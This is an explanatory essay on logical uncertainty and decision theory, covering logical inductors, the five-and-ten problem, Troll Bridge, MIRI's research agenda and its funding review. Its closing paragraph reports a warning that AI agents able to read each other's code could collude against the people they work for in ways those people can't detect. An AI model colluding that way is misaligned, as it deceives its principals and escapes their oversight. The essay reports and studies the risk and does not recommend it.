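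One reader therefore suggested being updateless about observations but not about calculations, so that an agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking. The reader accepted that the agent would lose some money to strangers with logical coins. Soto doubted that others would accept the same distinction, and cited the philosopher W. V. Quine's argument that no sharp boundary separates truths of logic from truths of fact. The reader answered that the boundary is clear enough for a program, which receives observations through an input channel and does calculations internally. This seems right for a simple program, but the boundary is less clear for an agent that reads the digit of pi off a calculator's display.

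### Does the policy view need metaphysics?

The post *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* asks what could justify an updateless choice to someone who never had a chance to commit to it. A predictor threatens to reveal an embarrassing secret unless the victim pays $100, and he threatens only people he expects to pay. An agent following functional decision theory, which chooses the best output for the agent's program, would refuse. The post argues that refusing makes sense to someone already facing the threat only if she assumes that other branches of reality exist, that her choice can change the past or make her present situation impossible, or that she might be an abstract computation instead of a physical person.

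Wei Dai replied that being updateless about observations fits well with the view that all possible worlds exist. On that view, seeing tails doesn't make the heads world any less real, so an agent has no reason to stop caring about it. He added that it "seemingly makes no sense" to extend this to impossible worlds. Early versions of his updateless decision theory updated on logical facts, and he was not very satisfied with the later version meant to change this. His point about impossible worlds is probably the best argument for a difference in kind, because it means that a natural defense of paying on the ordinary coin does not carry over to the digit. But the argument doesn't apply to people who defend paying on the coin without believing in other worlds.

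The post suggests a way to do without impossible worlds. Someone who has computed that a digit is even might have made a mistake, so she might live in a consistent world where it is odd. But this possibility doesn't justify paying if she has been careful. Paying is worthwhile only if the probability that the digit is odd is above 1/101, or about 1%. If she has checked her calculation well enough to leave a one-in-a-million chance of error, the expected value of paying is 0.000001 × $10,000 − 0.999999 × $100, or about −$99.99.

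In the discussion of Nesov's wager, another reader proposed a version that avoids this problem. If the stranger predicts by running an edited copy of the agent, an agent who computes "even" can't tell whether she is the original or the copy. Her uncertainty is then about where she is, and it can be large no matter how carefully she calculates. This justifies paying without appealing to an impossible world, but the argument doesn't apply if the stranger only estimates what she will do.

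A companion post, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, tries to get the same recommendations with less metaphysics. It advises people to commit now to doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to. An agent who makes this commitment before she knows a digit has an ordinary reason to pay later, because she is keeping to a plan that was sensible when she made it. The approach helps less with facts she has always known, because committing to pay never looked like a good bet.

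### How ignorant should the starting point be?

Wei Dai asked what deal the paperclip maker would have made if it hadn't known that the first digit of pi is odd, or that 1 + 1 = 2. These are logical facts too, and a rule that tells an agent to ignore the millionth digit needs a reason to stop there. Suppose the stranger asks for $100 if a statement is true, and would have paid $10,000 if it were false. For three true statements (assuming the trillionth digit is even), an updateless agent's choice depends on how much it works out before fixing its policy:

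| Worked out before choosing a policy | 1 + 1 = 2 | The 10,000th digit is even | The trillionth digit is even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sums | Refuse | Pay | Pay |
| Whatever a laptop can do in a minute | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |
| All of arithmetic | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

An agent that knew no arithmetic could not work out that paying is worth $4,950, so complete ignorance is ruled out. An agent with complete knowledge would never pay for the sake of an impossible world. Choosing a row between these extremes seems to require a principle.

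The 2013 workshop notes suggest that an agent should inherit its creators' ignorance of the digits, which they could not compute. This gives a definite answer, but two agents with different creators might then be unable to agree on a bargain. In the discussion of Wei Dai's problem, one participant proposed using the knowledge the parties share. That rule would let the paperclip maker keep control, because both AIs can compute the digit.

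A third proposal, from the discussion of the 2012 post on logical probabilities, compares the lengths of proofs. A short argument may show what an agent would do if a remote digit of pi were even, while any proof that the digit is odd is very long. The stranger can then use the short argument and ignore the contradiction. The disproof of 1 + 1 = 3 is so short that an argument about the agent is unlikely to be shorter. The proposal therefore explains why a digit of pi makes a better coin than a simple sum. But it makes the difference one of degree, and an agent's choice could change when someone finds a shorter proof.

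### What would settle the question

One way to settle the question would be to find an agent that meets a single standard of good choice for both coins and digits, which would show that logical uncertainty needs no separate foundations. Such an agent would learn arithmetic, pay in the wager when the digit was unpredictable at the starting point, and still compute the digit for a plain bet. It also would not choose to replace itself with an agent of a different design, a property called tiling. *Understanding Trust* (2025), by Demski and two co-authors, proves basic results about tiling for several versions of updateless decision theory. Most importantly, the standard would have to determine how ignorant the starting point should be, instead of leaving that choice to the designer.

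A theorem could also settle the matter the other way, but it would have to show that some computable agent can meet a reasonable standard when the stranger tosses coins, and that none can when he uses digits with the same payoffs. Soto's trade-off does not show this, because it also arises for coins.

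## Can a theory of belief be finished before a theory of action?

A forecaster can check whether her credence in rain was sensible without betting on it, because the weather doesn't depend on her bet. She can also check her credence about a digit of pi once somebody computes the digit. But if she predicts what would happen if she quit her job, and she never quits, nothing that happens later will show whether she was right.

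In their 2014 agenda, Soares and Fallenstein suggest getting the credences right first and adding a rule for acting on them later. Others think that an agent's credences about its own choices can't be judged separately from those choices, because the choices determine which credences are tested against experience.

### Choosing by a logical inductor's prices

A logical inductor assigns prices to logical sentences that no efficient trader can exploit. The simplest way to add a decision rule is to have an agent use the inductor to pick the action with the highest expected utility conditional on taking it. Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* applies this rule to a repeated choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. For at least one logical inductor, the agent takes the $5 every time.

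The failure depends on how traders bet on the consequences of an action. Let T be "the agent takes the $10" and W be "the agent gets $10", and suppose the market probability of W given T is 20%. A trader who thinks this is too low can buy one share of "T and W" and sell a fifth of a share of T, which costs nothing in total at market prices. If the agent takes the $10, the trader gains 80 cents if W is true and loses 20 cents if it is false. If the agent takes the $5, both kinds of share are worthless, so the bet is void.

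Suppose that one trader starts with most of the money in the market. She bets that taking the $5 yields $5 and that taking the $10 yields nothing, so the agent takes the $5. Her bets about the $5 are accurate and her bets about the $10 are void, so she keeps her money and does the same in the next round. A trader who bets correctly about the $10 can't profit from her mistake, because his bets are void too. The market meets the standard for a logical inductor even though the agent gives up $5 in every round.

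One reader pointed out in the post's discussion that this case has a fix. PA can prove what each bill is worth, so the agent would take the $10 if its inductor respected "and", "or" and "not" and gave probability 1 to everything already proved. The difficulty remains when an agent can't prove the payoffs and has to rely on patterns. Another reader suggested funding extra traders to keep the market's probability for each action above some minimum. But the rich trader loses money only if the agent takes the $10, so a higher market probability of that isn't enough by itself.

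### What exploration costs

If the agent explores by occasionally taking each action at unpredictable times, the rich trader loses money on the mistaken bets, and the agent comes to take the $10 in almost every round.

Exploration is dangerous when some actions are disastrous. An agent that explores 1% of the time acts at random about 10,000 times in a million decisions. Meulemans and colleagues note that exploration can guarantee an optimal policy in the long run and still leave an agent incapacitated. The guarantee still holds in that case because every policy is optimal for an agent that can no longer affect anything.

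It also distorts what the agent learns. Suppose the agent keeps the bill it takes and also receives $1,000 times the probability that a predictor gives to its taking the $5. The predictor knows only as much as the agent, so it can't foresee when the agent will explore. If the agent takes its less usual bill 1% of the time, the payoffs are:

| Agent's habit | Payoff when it takes the $5 | Payoff when it takes the $10 |
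|---|---|---|
| Usually takes the $5 | $995 | $1,000 |
| Usually takes the $10 | $15 | $20 |

The agent finds that taking the $10 pays $5 more whatever it usually does, so it learns to take the $10 and ends up with about $20 a round instead of $995. Similarly, in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that tries to imitate it, the agent discovers that it does better by defecting unexpectedly, and the opponent learns to expect defection. *Mixed Strategy Ratifiability Implies CDT EDT* argues more generally that evidential decision theory agrees with causal decision theory if every action has some minimum probability and the agent knows its own probabilities when it chooses.

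Someone who wants to finish the theory of belief first can blame the decision rule for this loss, because the agent's estimates are accurate and its mistake is to compare single actions when it should compare habits. That defense doesn't work for the agent that thinks the $10 bill is worthless, because its estimate is bad and the standard for good credences permits it.

### Troll Bridge

Exploration resembles the chicken rule, which makes an agent take an action if it proves that it won't. Both keep an agent from being certain that it will avoid an action. Demski's *Troll Bridge*, which credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, shows that the troll bridge puzzle causes problems for both. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* presents an earlier version of the puzzle, without the troll, in reply to a conjecture of Garrabrant's.

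As before, crossing safely is worth 10, staying put 0 and being blown up −10. The troll destroys the bridge only if the agent crosses because its reasoning is unsound. In the first version, unsound reasoning means that PA is inconsistent. The agent searches PA for proofs of each action's value, takes the action with the highest proved value, and stays put by default.

Let B be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". If PA proves B and the agent crosses anyway, the agent must also have found a proof that crossing yields more than −10. The two proofs imply that the agent doesn't cross, but PA can also prove that it does, with a proof that follows the agent's program line by line. PA is then inconsistent, so the troll blows up the bridge and B is true. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves B, and the agent doesn't cross.

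Demski accepts the agent's refusal to cross in this version, because an agent that acts only on proofs can't prove that PA is consistent and so can't prove that the bridge is safe. He criticizes the agent for being certain that the bridge would explode when it ought to be unsure. The agent reasons as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

#### The version with probabilities

An agent that weighs risks should do better. If it gave an explosion a 1% chance, crossing would be worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8. An earlier observation also gave reason to hope that probabilities would help. According to Demski and two co-authors (2025), Stuart Armstrong had noted that the obstacle Löb's theorem creates for trusting a successor doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically.

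The agent in this version is certain of everything PA proves. If it gives crossing a probability of 0, it crosses, and if it gives staying a probability of 0, it stays. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected payoff and stays if there is a tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the first rule. The argument now has four steps:

1. Suppose PA proves B, and suppose the agent crosses.
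2. The agent is certain of B, so it expects −10 from crossing and can't have crossed for the payoff.
3. It must have crossed because it gave crossing a probability of 0, so the troll blows up the bridge.
4. So if PA proves B, B is true, and by Löb's theorem PA proves B.

The agent stays, and the argument doesn't depend on the size of the risk. If an explosion meant a loss of only 0.000001, crossing would be worthwhile unless an explosion was more than 99.99999% likely, but the agent would still refuse to cross.

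The agent only has to accept the proofs it finds and eventually find this one; it doesn't have to be logically omniscient. Demski says, without giving the proof, that an exploring agent with a logical inductor comes to refuse to cross if the troll punishes exploratory crossings too. Such an agent might cross safely for a long time, earning 10 each time, before it discovers the argument and stops. An agent that learns only from rewards and does no logic can avoid this. If it initially expects crossing to go well, it crosses, gets 10 and keeps crossing.

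Demski calls the result a catch-22. An agent without the chicken rule can reject a good action because of a spurious proof like the one in the five-and-ten problem, but an agent with the rule can refuse to cross the bridge.

### Is refusing to cross a mistake?

One reader of Demski's post thought the first argument was sane. On this reader's account, if the agent crosses, it must have proved its own reasoning consistent. Only an inconsistent system can do that, so the agent should not cross.

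Demski answered with an example from chess. A player sees that she can force checkmate in four moves by putting her queen in danger. She reasons that only a poor player would endanger her queen and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, so she rejects the move. The reader replied that someone whose skill varies from day to day might be right to reason this way. Demski conceded that a foolish-looking move can be evidence of more mistakes to come, but not when those mistakes are the only reason the move looks foolish. He could imagine excusing the agent that relies on proofs. The probabilistic agent's reasoning still seemed "completely wrong" to him, because that agent can take a calculated risk and has no independent reason to think crossing is foolish.

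The best diagnosis seems to be another reader's suggestion that the agent's inference is correct for an observer but not for the agent while it is deciding. Anyone who knows the agent's code and sees it step onto the bridge should expect an explosion, because such an agent crosses only when something has gone wrong. The agent's conditional credence is therefore a good forecast. But to decide well, the agent needs a different probability, one that doesn't treat crossing as evidence that the agent is unsound.

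Demski doubts that the agent could just stop thinking before it finds the argument. The proof is short, and an agent's earliest conclusions are unreliable, so any stopping point early enough to avoid the proof may be too early for sensible beliefs.

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, he proposes letting the agent choose by counterfactual expectations that can differ from its conditional credences. A proof of B then no longer implies that the agent won't cross, so the argument fails. In the discussion of the puzzle, he adds that experience should correct these expectations whenever the agent takes the relevant action. An agent that has crossed safely many times can keep expecting 10 from crossing.

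A reader worried about an agent that would act against a proof. Demski accepted this as a necessary sacrifice for a solution, and added that the agent would never see such a proof, since the argument for B no longer works. A more serious limitation is that an agent's experience corrects its expectations only about the actions it takes. An agent that starts out afraid of the bridge, or of the $10 bill, may never learn that it was wrong.

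### Judging beliefs and choices together

Some theories set a joint standard for an agent's estimates and choices. *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, an early sketch by Benson-Tilsen, describes an agent that learns from what other agents did and from what traders predicted. Oesterheld and colleagues' theory of bounded inductive rationality requires an agent to test any hypothesis that repeatedly predicts a higher reward than the agent expects. If the agent always takes the $5, the hypothesis "take the $10, and expect $10" meets this condition, so the agent must test it. Every test pays $10, so the agent must eventually accept the hypothesis.

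By the same reasoning, this agent crosses the bridge if PA is consistent and the troll doesn't punish tests. The hypothesis "Cross, and expect 10" always earns the reward it promises. The theory gives no special weight to a proof of B, and a hypothesis that predicts an explosion promises too little reward to be chosen instead. If the troll does punish tests, the agent may stay put, but only because it has seen the bridge explode.

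The theory never refers to the rewards of untaken options, so it can't use the common standard of regret, which is how much more another option would have paid. Oesterheld and colleagues use a version of Newcomb's problem to show how that standard can go wrong. Let p be the probability that the agent picks option A. Option A pays 0.25 + p/2, and option B pays p/4 more than A. An agent that always picks A earns 0.75 and has a regret of 0.25. To minimize regret, the agent would have to always pick B, which reduces its regret to zero but also reduces its earnings to 0.25.

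Their theory therefore avoids the problem of the $10 bill by requiring tests, but tests have some of the same drawbacks as exploration. The agent may have to try a disastrous action to learn that it is disastrous. Also, if a weak predictor can't foresee the tests, an agent that usually takes the $10 will find that taking the $5 pays badly whenever it tests that option, and it can keep missing the $1,000 reward.

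#### Asymptotic decision theory

Asymptotic decision theory gets that reward without exploring. In *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)*, the agent starts with a finite list of models of its situation, called embedders, which are functions that take a strategy and return a payoff. The agent discards any model that gives the wrong payoff for what the agent actually does. From the rest, it picks the model with the highest possible payoff and follows the best strategy in that model. If the actual payoff is lower than the model predicted, the agent is more likely to discard that model at the next check.

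In the example with the weak predictor, the true model inserts "always take the $5" as both the agent's action and the prediction, so it predicts a payoff of $1,005. The agent tries this strategy and gets the money. Similarly, an agent that has been taking the $5 can't rule out either a model in which the $10 is worthless or one in which it is worth $10. It picks the second because that model predicts a higher payoff.

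This optimism works only if the list of models is finite. Suppose a button gives an electric shock every time, and the agent has one model in which the shocks stop after the first press, another in which they stop after the second, and so on forever. However many shocks the agent has had, some model consistent with them predicts that the next press will be pleasant.

The theory's guarantees have not held up well either. The original paper included a theorem that the agent would do at least as well as every strategy on its list. The later writeup gives a counterexample in which the agent has to make the same move as an opponent that behaves exactly as it does. Always choosing left and always choosing right both succeed, but the agent rates them equally, so it mixes them and fails half the time. The writeup proposed a weaker conjecture, but *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* (2018) reports that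 the game of chicken refutes it. *Where Does ADT Go Wrong* suggests that whatever lets the theory handle weak predictors may also keep it from handling other problems.

Even a repaired version would not explain where counterfactuals come from, because someone has to write the models, and each model already specifies what would happen under every strategy. The agent checks the models only against what it actually does.

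#### Beliefs that nothing contradicts

Meulemans and colleagues define an equilibrium in which each agent's policy is the best one given its beliefs, and those beliefs correctly predict what happens. Beliefs about actions that nobody takes can still be false. This does little harm for ordinary agents in repeated games if they know their own payoffs and see every move, because their play then matches that of some Nash equilibrium. That result does not hold in general when agents also have to learn their own payoffs.

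One of their examples is a repeated prisoner's dilemma between two identical agents who don't know that they are identical. Each starts with some credence that the other is a copy. Suppose each also thinks that an unrelated player would have a 25% chance of always defecting against a defector. If their credence that the other is a copy is above 0.25/1.25, or 20%, the agents defect for a while and then cooperate forever. At 20% or below, they always defect. Neither pair sees anything that contradicts its beliefs, although the pair that cooperates does much better. The answer to the counterfactual question therefore still depends on the agents' starting beliefs, even when the two conditions hold.

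*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) answers such a question in an easier case. A gambler who feels inclined to play machine 1 compares what she would win by following that inclination with what she would win by playing machine 0 instead. She could estimate both by noting her inclination each time and sometimes going against it, because her inclination is separate from her final choice. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent is reasoning about the final output of its own program, so it can't observe that output first and then do something else.

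### Results that would favor each side

The strongest support for finishing the theory of belief first would be a condition on credences alone that makes a simple decision rule work. An agent that met the condition would take the $10, get the reward from the weak predictor and cross the bridge. The condition could not only check bets that get settled, because the rich trader has a perfect record on those. Requiring certainty about whatever has a proof solves the problem of the two bills, but also makes the agent refuse to cross the bridge.

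Oesterheld and colleagues conjecture that agents meeting their standard could be built from logical inductors and pseudorandom choices. If they are right, a finished theory of belief needs only a small addition to produce good choices, though they don't think rationality should require randomizing. They also ask whether a stronger version of their standard could imply coherence properties like those of logical inductors. If so, good credences would follow from a theory of choice, and a theory of belief would not have to come first.

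A general version of the rich trader's example would help the other side most. This would be a theorem that any standard that tests credences only by settled bets allows some agent to pass up a better action forever. Even that theorem would apply only to credences about the results of actions the agent doesn't take. A theory of credences about digits of pi, or about anything else that is revealed whatever the agent does, could still be finished before a theory of action.

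## Does building trustworthy AI require this theory?

Much of the work on logical uncertainty came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studied uncertainty about digits of pi mainly as practice for a harder problem. Its researchers expected AI systems to become smarter than people, and thought nobody could safely rely on them without a theory of how such systems ought to reason. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, call this program one of the most controversial and ambitious approaches to AI safety.

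### The institute's argument

An AI system that makes plans has to predict their consequences, and it can rarely finish the calculation. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, describes the whole problem of AI as one of logical uncertainty. Let f be the function that takes an AI's next action and returns how good the world will be if the AI takes it. The AI's task is to find an action for which f is high. Even with a complete description of f, the AI can't calculate its value for every action, so it needs credences about those values. It also needs a decision theory to pick the right version of f, because people disagree about what "if the AI takes this action" should mean. Soares found it worrying that nobody knew, even in principle, how to assign those credences or choose f properly.

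Soares and Fallenstein did not think testing could make up for this. They cite a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a program to evolve a circuit that would produce a regular signal. The program instead turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio, which picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers. The circuit passed its test but would presumably have failed in a room without computers. A smarter system could find stranger solutions, so Soares and Fallenstein wanted a formal account of the problem a system is meant to solve and of why it can be expected to solve it.

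Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theoretical foundation for intelligence in general, like the one Claude Shannon gave computer chess in 1950. Shannon described an ideal player that lists every legal move, every reply, and so on to the end of every possible game, then works backward. A position is won if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and lost if every move leads to one that is won for the opponent. Edgar Allan Poe lacked this description in 1836, when he argued that no mere machine could play chess because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the last, whereas no particular move follows from a position on the board. No computer could finish Shannon's list, so a practical program looks some moves ahead and estimates the value of the positions it reaches, but its designers know what it is estimating.

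### Building, checking and understanding

The claim that AI needs a theory of logical uncertainty can mean several things:

- Engineers need the theory to build very capable systems.
- They need it to check that a system they have built reasons reliably.
- They need it to say what reliable reasoning is, so that they understand what they are asking of the system.

One reader of *Applications of logical uncertainty*, a post on LessWrong, argued that every search problem in AI is a case of logical uncertainty, so a poor understanding of it could be holding up a lot of progress. The post's author had worked on predicting how proteins fold. A protein's chemical makeup and the laws of physics imply its shape, but the exact calculation would never finish. The author hoped that a theory of logical uncertainty would turn the laws of physics into starting probabilities, which laboratory measurements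 could then update. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the prediction problem for single proteins by learning from known structures. It also reports how confident it is in each part of a prediction, although its developers didn't give it a general theory of how to assign probabilities to the consequences of physical laws.

Soares and Fallenstein feared that engineers would build smarter-than-human systems from methods they barely understood, and they thought such systems were unlikely to serve human interests. They argued for the theory as a way to understand and check AI systems, and did not claim that engineers need it to build capable ones.

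### Open Philanthropy's review

In 2016 the funder Open Philanthropy reviewed five results that the institute ranked among its best from the previous 18 months. Four were about logical uncertainty, including logical induction, inductive coherence, and an early version of Kosoy's theory of estimators. Four technical advisers and eight outside academics assessed the written papers. On the whole they found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The total output seemed comparable to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. No outside academics reviewed logical induction, because the institute had not yet written it up and had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential.

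Open Philanthropy also concluded, more tentatively, that the research had little potential to reduce the risks of AI compared with other work it could fund. Its advisers agreed strongly that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy gave the institute $500,000 instead of the $1.5 million a year for two years that it had considered. It later renewed its support with $3.75 million over three years.

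One adviser made an objection that applies to most of the theory. Inductive coherence requires a reasoner to notice certain patterns eventually, but a system that never notices them could still be safe if it is suitably unsure about what it can't prove. An inductively coherent system may also be certain of something false, as long as more computation would correct it. The adviser wanted to know whether a given system behaves reasonably with the computing power it has.

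The adviser's example of better research was Double Q-learning, which fixes a flaw in Q-learning, a popular way of training agents by reward. Q-learning estimates the value of each action and relies on the highest estimate, which tends to be too high on average. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The higher estimate is 1 three times out of four and −1 otherwise, for an average of 0.5. Double Q-learning keeps two separate sets of estimates, using one to choose the action and the other to value it. In this example, that lowers the average to the correct value of 0.

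Soares agreed that such research was worthwhile, but expected machine learning researchers to do it without the institute's help. He counted even an algorithm far too slow for practical use as progress, because the existing ideal theories of learning were uncomputable and still didn't cover mathematical conjectures. Another adviser expected real systems to rely on heuristics instead of proofs. Soares replied that a heuristic probably won't work well if the ideal it approximates doesn't work.

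He thought the real disagreement was that he was more pessimistic than the advisers about making an AI safe when nobody understands its reasoning, and more optimistic that basic research could change what kind of advanced AI comes first. The institute's fundraising appeal that autumn, *MIRI update and fundraising case*, argues that aligning AI with human interests could easily be many times harder than building it.

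Soares's replies defend the theory as a way of understanding what good reasoning is, but they give little support to the claim about checking. A logical inductor can assign a badly wrong probability to any single sentence, so an engineer who learned that a system was a logical inductor still wouldn't know whether to believe its current answers.

### Dewey's 10%

Dewey (2017), who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, gave a fuller assessment in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, after spending about 100 hours studying the institute's agenda. He agreed that theories such as AIXI were unsatisfactory, and that people should be very worried about an advanced AI if they had no description of how it worked that made them confident in it. But he doubted that the kind of theory the institute was pursuing would provide such a description.

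He had found no case in which a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone fix or design a real AI system, although AIXI and Solomonoff's theory had been around for years. He doubted that describing a neural network as an approximation to Solomonoff's method, even if possible, would help anyone understand how the network could fail. Few AI researchers had taken up the work. He put the chance that a mature theory would significantly help people build aligned AI at about 20% if they did little other safety research, and at about 10% once he allowed for the alternatives.

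He instead favored training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. A very harmful decision would then have to come from a series of steps that people had endorsed. He acknowledged that reliable systems might require a theory of logical uncertainty, though he thought this unlikely.

In the discussion of Dewey's post, Soares compared gaps in the theory to a decision by the designers of the programming language C in the early 1970s to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length at the start. The choice seemed minor, but it has been a major source of security flaws ever since. Soares thought that mistakes about how a system should reason might be just as hard to undo later. He had no specific disaster in mind from ignoring logical uncertainty. He expected a good theory of logical uncertainty to help as Bayesian probability helps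 machine learning researchers, who use it to justify and analyze methods that don't follow it exactly.

This answers the complaint that no real system will satisfy the axioms. But it also makes the theory less important, because engineers often build useful systems without a Bayesian justification. Christiano, who had been the most optimistic of the four advisers about the institute's work, added that logical inductors have reliability problems much like those of machine learning. Anyone who built an AI on the theory would have to solve those problems too.

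Ngo (2026) argues in *What just happened?* that Open Philanthropy should have given the institute far more. He says the institute had shown that it understood the dangers of AI earlier than almost anyone, and that Dewey deferred to the taste of researchers who did not yet take those dangers seriously. The criticism of Dewey seems partly unfair, because he gave the most weight to the four advisers, who he thought did understand the importance of the problem. But Dewey also gave some evidence for Ngo's side. He considered the institute's decision theory a very significant advance, and few professional philosophers had taken that up either.

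### Whether there is a simple theory to find

Some critics doubt that good reasoning has a compact theory. Momentum is mass times velocity for any object, but no biologist can write a similar equation for an organism's evolutionary fitness, which depends on its whole body and its surroundings. If good reasoning is more like fitness, a few axioms about credences will leave out most of what makes a reasoner good.

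Defenders reply that fitness is still central to biology, and that biologists would understand evolution much less well without it. A theory of reasoning could be useful in the same way even if nobody could calculate with it. This reply supports the claim that a theory would help us understand reasoning, but an engineer who wants to check a particular system needs something she can measure.

Ngo was fairly dismissive of this research for his first five years in AI safety and took it up about two years before writing his retrospective. When a reader objected that intelligence is probably too complicated for a theory like those of physics, he answered that people could have said the same about motion before Newton and life before Darwin, though he accepted that some fields remain messy. His examples are all successes, so they show that a simple theory can emerge unexpectedly, but not how often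 this happens.

### Where the researchers went

The institute had already begun to diversify its research in May 2016, when it announced a second agenda based on machine learning. According to its June 2024 newsletter, its agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, left to continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had come to doubt that such work would produce important results in time, and the institute now focuses on warning the public and policymakers about advanced AI.

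Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, whose work on estimating the behavior of neural networks grew out of the search for a heuristic estimator. Demski continues to study when an agent can trust its successors. Not everyone who helped start the field thinks it will make AI safer. An early contributor to the work on cooperation by Löb's theorem, writing in the discussion of Ngo's retrospective, described agent foundations as an extremely enjoyable area of mathematics and philosophy without much connection to the AI systems companies are developing now.

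### Theorems without the theory

Live Science reported in "Why would you ruin your career?" (September 2026) that OpenAI had published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on September 8. The problem is whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. In 88 hours, about 10,000 AI agents found a computer-checked proof that they can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude, followed in November. Searching for a proof involves logical uncertainty throughout, because the searcher has to judge which unproved steps are likely to be true and worth attempting. These systems learned to make such judgments in training and, as far as anyone outside the companies knows, don't use a logical inductor or any other explicit theory of them.

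This is strong evidence against the claim that engineers need the theory to build capable systems. It also matches the conditions under which Open Philanthropy's advisers expected the research to be least useful, since deep learning produced these systems within about ten years of the review.

The two proofs affect the claim about checking less. Computers have checked every step of both, so mathematicians can accept the theorems without trusting the AI's judgment. But an AI that recommends a medical treatment or predicts that a plan will be safe usually can't prove that it is right, so people still have to decide how far to trust its reasoning.

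A proof checker also can't check whether the AI proved what people wanted. Levine gives the example of a tool for proving inequalities that produces a correct formal proof of a weaker statement than the mathematician intended. For instance, someone might want a proof that x² + 1 is at least 2x for every real number and get one that covers only whole numbers. The checker would accept that proof because it correctly proves the weaker statement.

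The results don't affect the claim about understanding. The Navier–Stokes problem came with an exact statement of what would count as a solution, but nobody has such a statement for good reasoning under logical uncertainty. Soares and Fallenstein had anticipated this difficulty when discussing what people can safely delegate to machines. Someone who knows probability theory could ask an AI for better approximations to Bayesian reasoning. Before probability theory existed, people could only have asked for good ways to revise their confidence, and they would have had trouble judging the answer.

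AI could still greatly speed up the research. It might soon settle precise questions, such as whether one can build the agents of Oesterheld and colleagues from logical inductors. A proof would not show that their standard is the right one, but researchers could take days instead of years to learn what a proposed standard implies, and discard bad standards sooner.

### Checking a system by its record

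An engineer can also check a system's credences without this theory, by comparing them with which statements turn out to be true. Suppose an AI assigns a probability of 90% to each of 200 unproved statements, and 150 are later proved and the other 50 disproved. If the AI were well calibrated, about 180 would have been true. If the statements are unrelated, the number would rarely differ from 180 by more than about ten by chance, so the AI is overconfident. These tests are easier to run now that AI can prove or disprove many statements quickly, and they address the adviser's question about how a given system behaves with the computing power it has.

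But the statements that get settled first are probably the easier ones, and an AI that does well on those may do worse on the rest. Predictions about actions that nobody takes never get settled. Calibration is also an easy test to pass. If half the statements in a set are true, an AI can pass by answering 50% every time.

The theory can help with some of these gaps by providing tests that don't require knowing the answers. For example, before a program finishes, an engineer can check whether an AI's credences in outputs it knows are mutually exclusive add up to more than 1. An AI could pass such tests and still have poor credences, but a failure would reveal a fault that its record on settled questions might not show. This role in checking is much smaller than the one the institute had in mind, and it requires only the simplest parts of the theory.

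### Programs that read each other's code

Levine's September 2026 invitation to mathematicians gives a different reason to want the theory. AI agents are beginning to make deals with one another, and unlike people, they may be able to read each other's code. FairBot, a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will, shows that programs can use this access to cooperate safely. But a version with a time limit defects if it doesn't find a proof in time, even against a program that is almost certain to cooperate.

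Levine presents logical uncertainty as the next step. An agent that waits for proof that the other program will cooperate would turn down many good deals. Before it has a proof, it could use the probability that a logical inductor assigns to the sentence "the other program cooperates". Suppose a deal gains the agent 3 if the other program cooperates and loses it 10 otherwise. The deal is worth taking if the probability of cooperation is above 10/13, or about 77%.

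Logical induction is only a partial answer. Its guarantees cover the long run, not a single deal with an unfamiliar program. If the other program bases its choice on a prediction of what the agent will do, the agent also needs to know how that choice would change if the agent acted differently, which is again the problem of logical counterfactuals.

Better credences of this kind would not necessarily make AI safer. An agent that can judge whether another program will keep a bargain can use that ability to trade honestly or to conspire. Levine warns that agents able to read each other's code could collude against the people they work for in ways those people can't detect.
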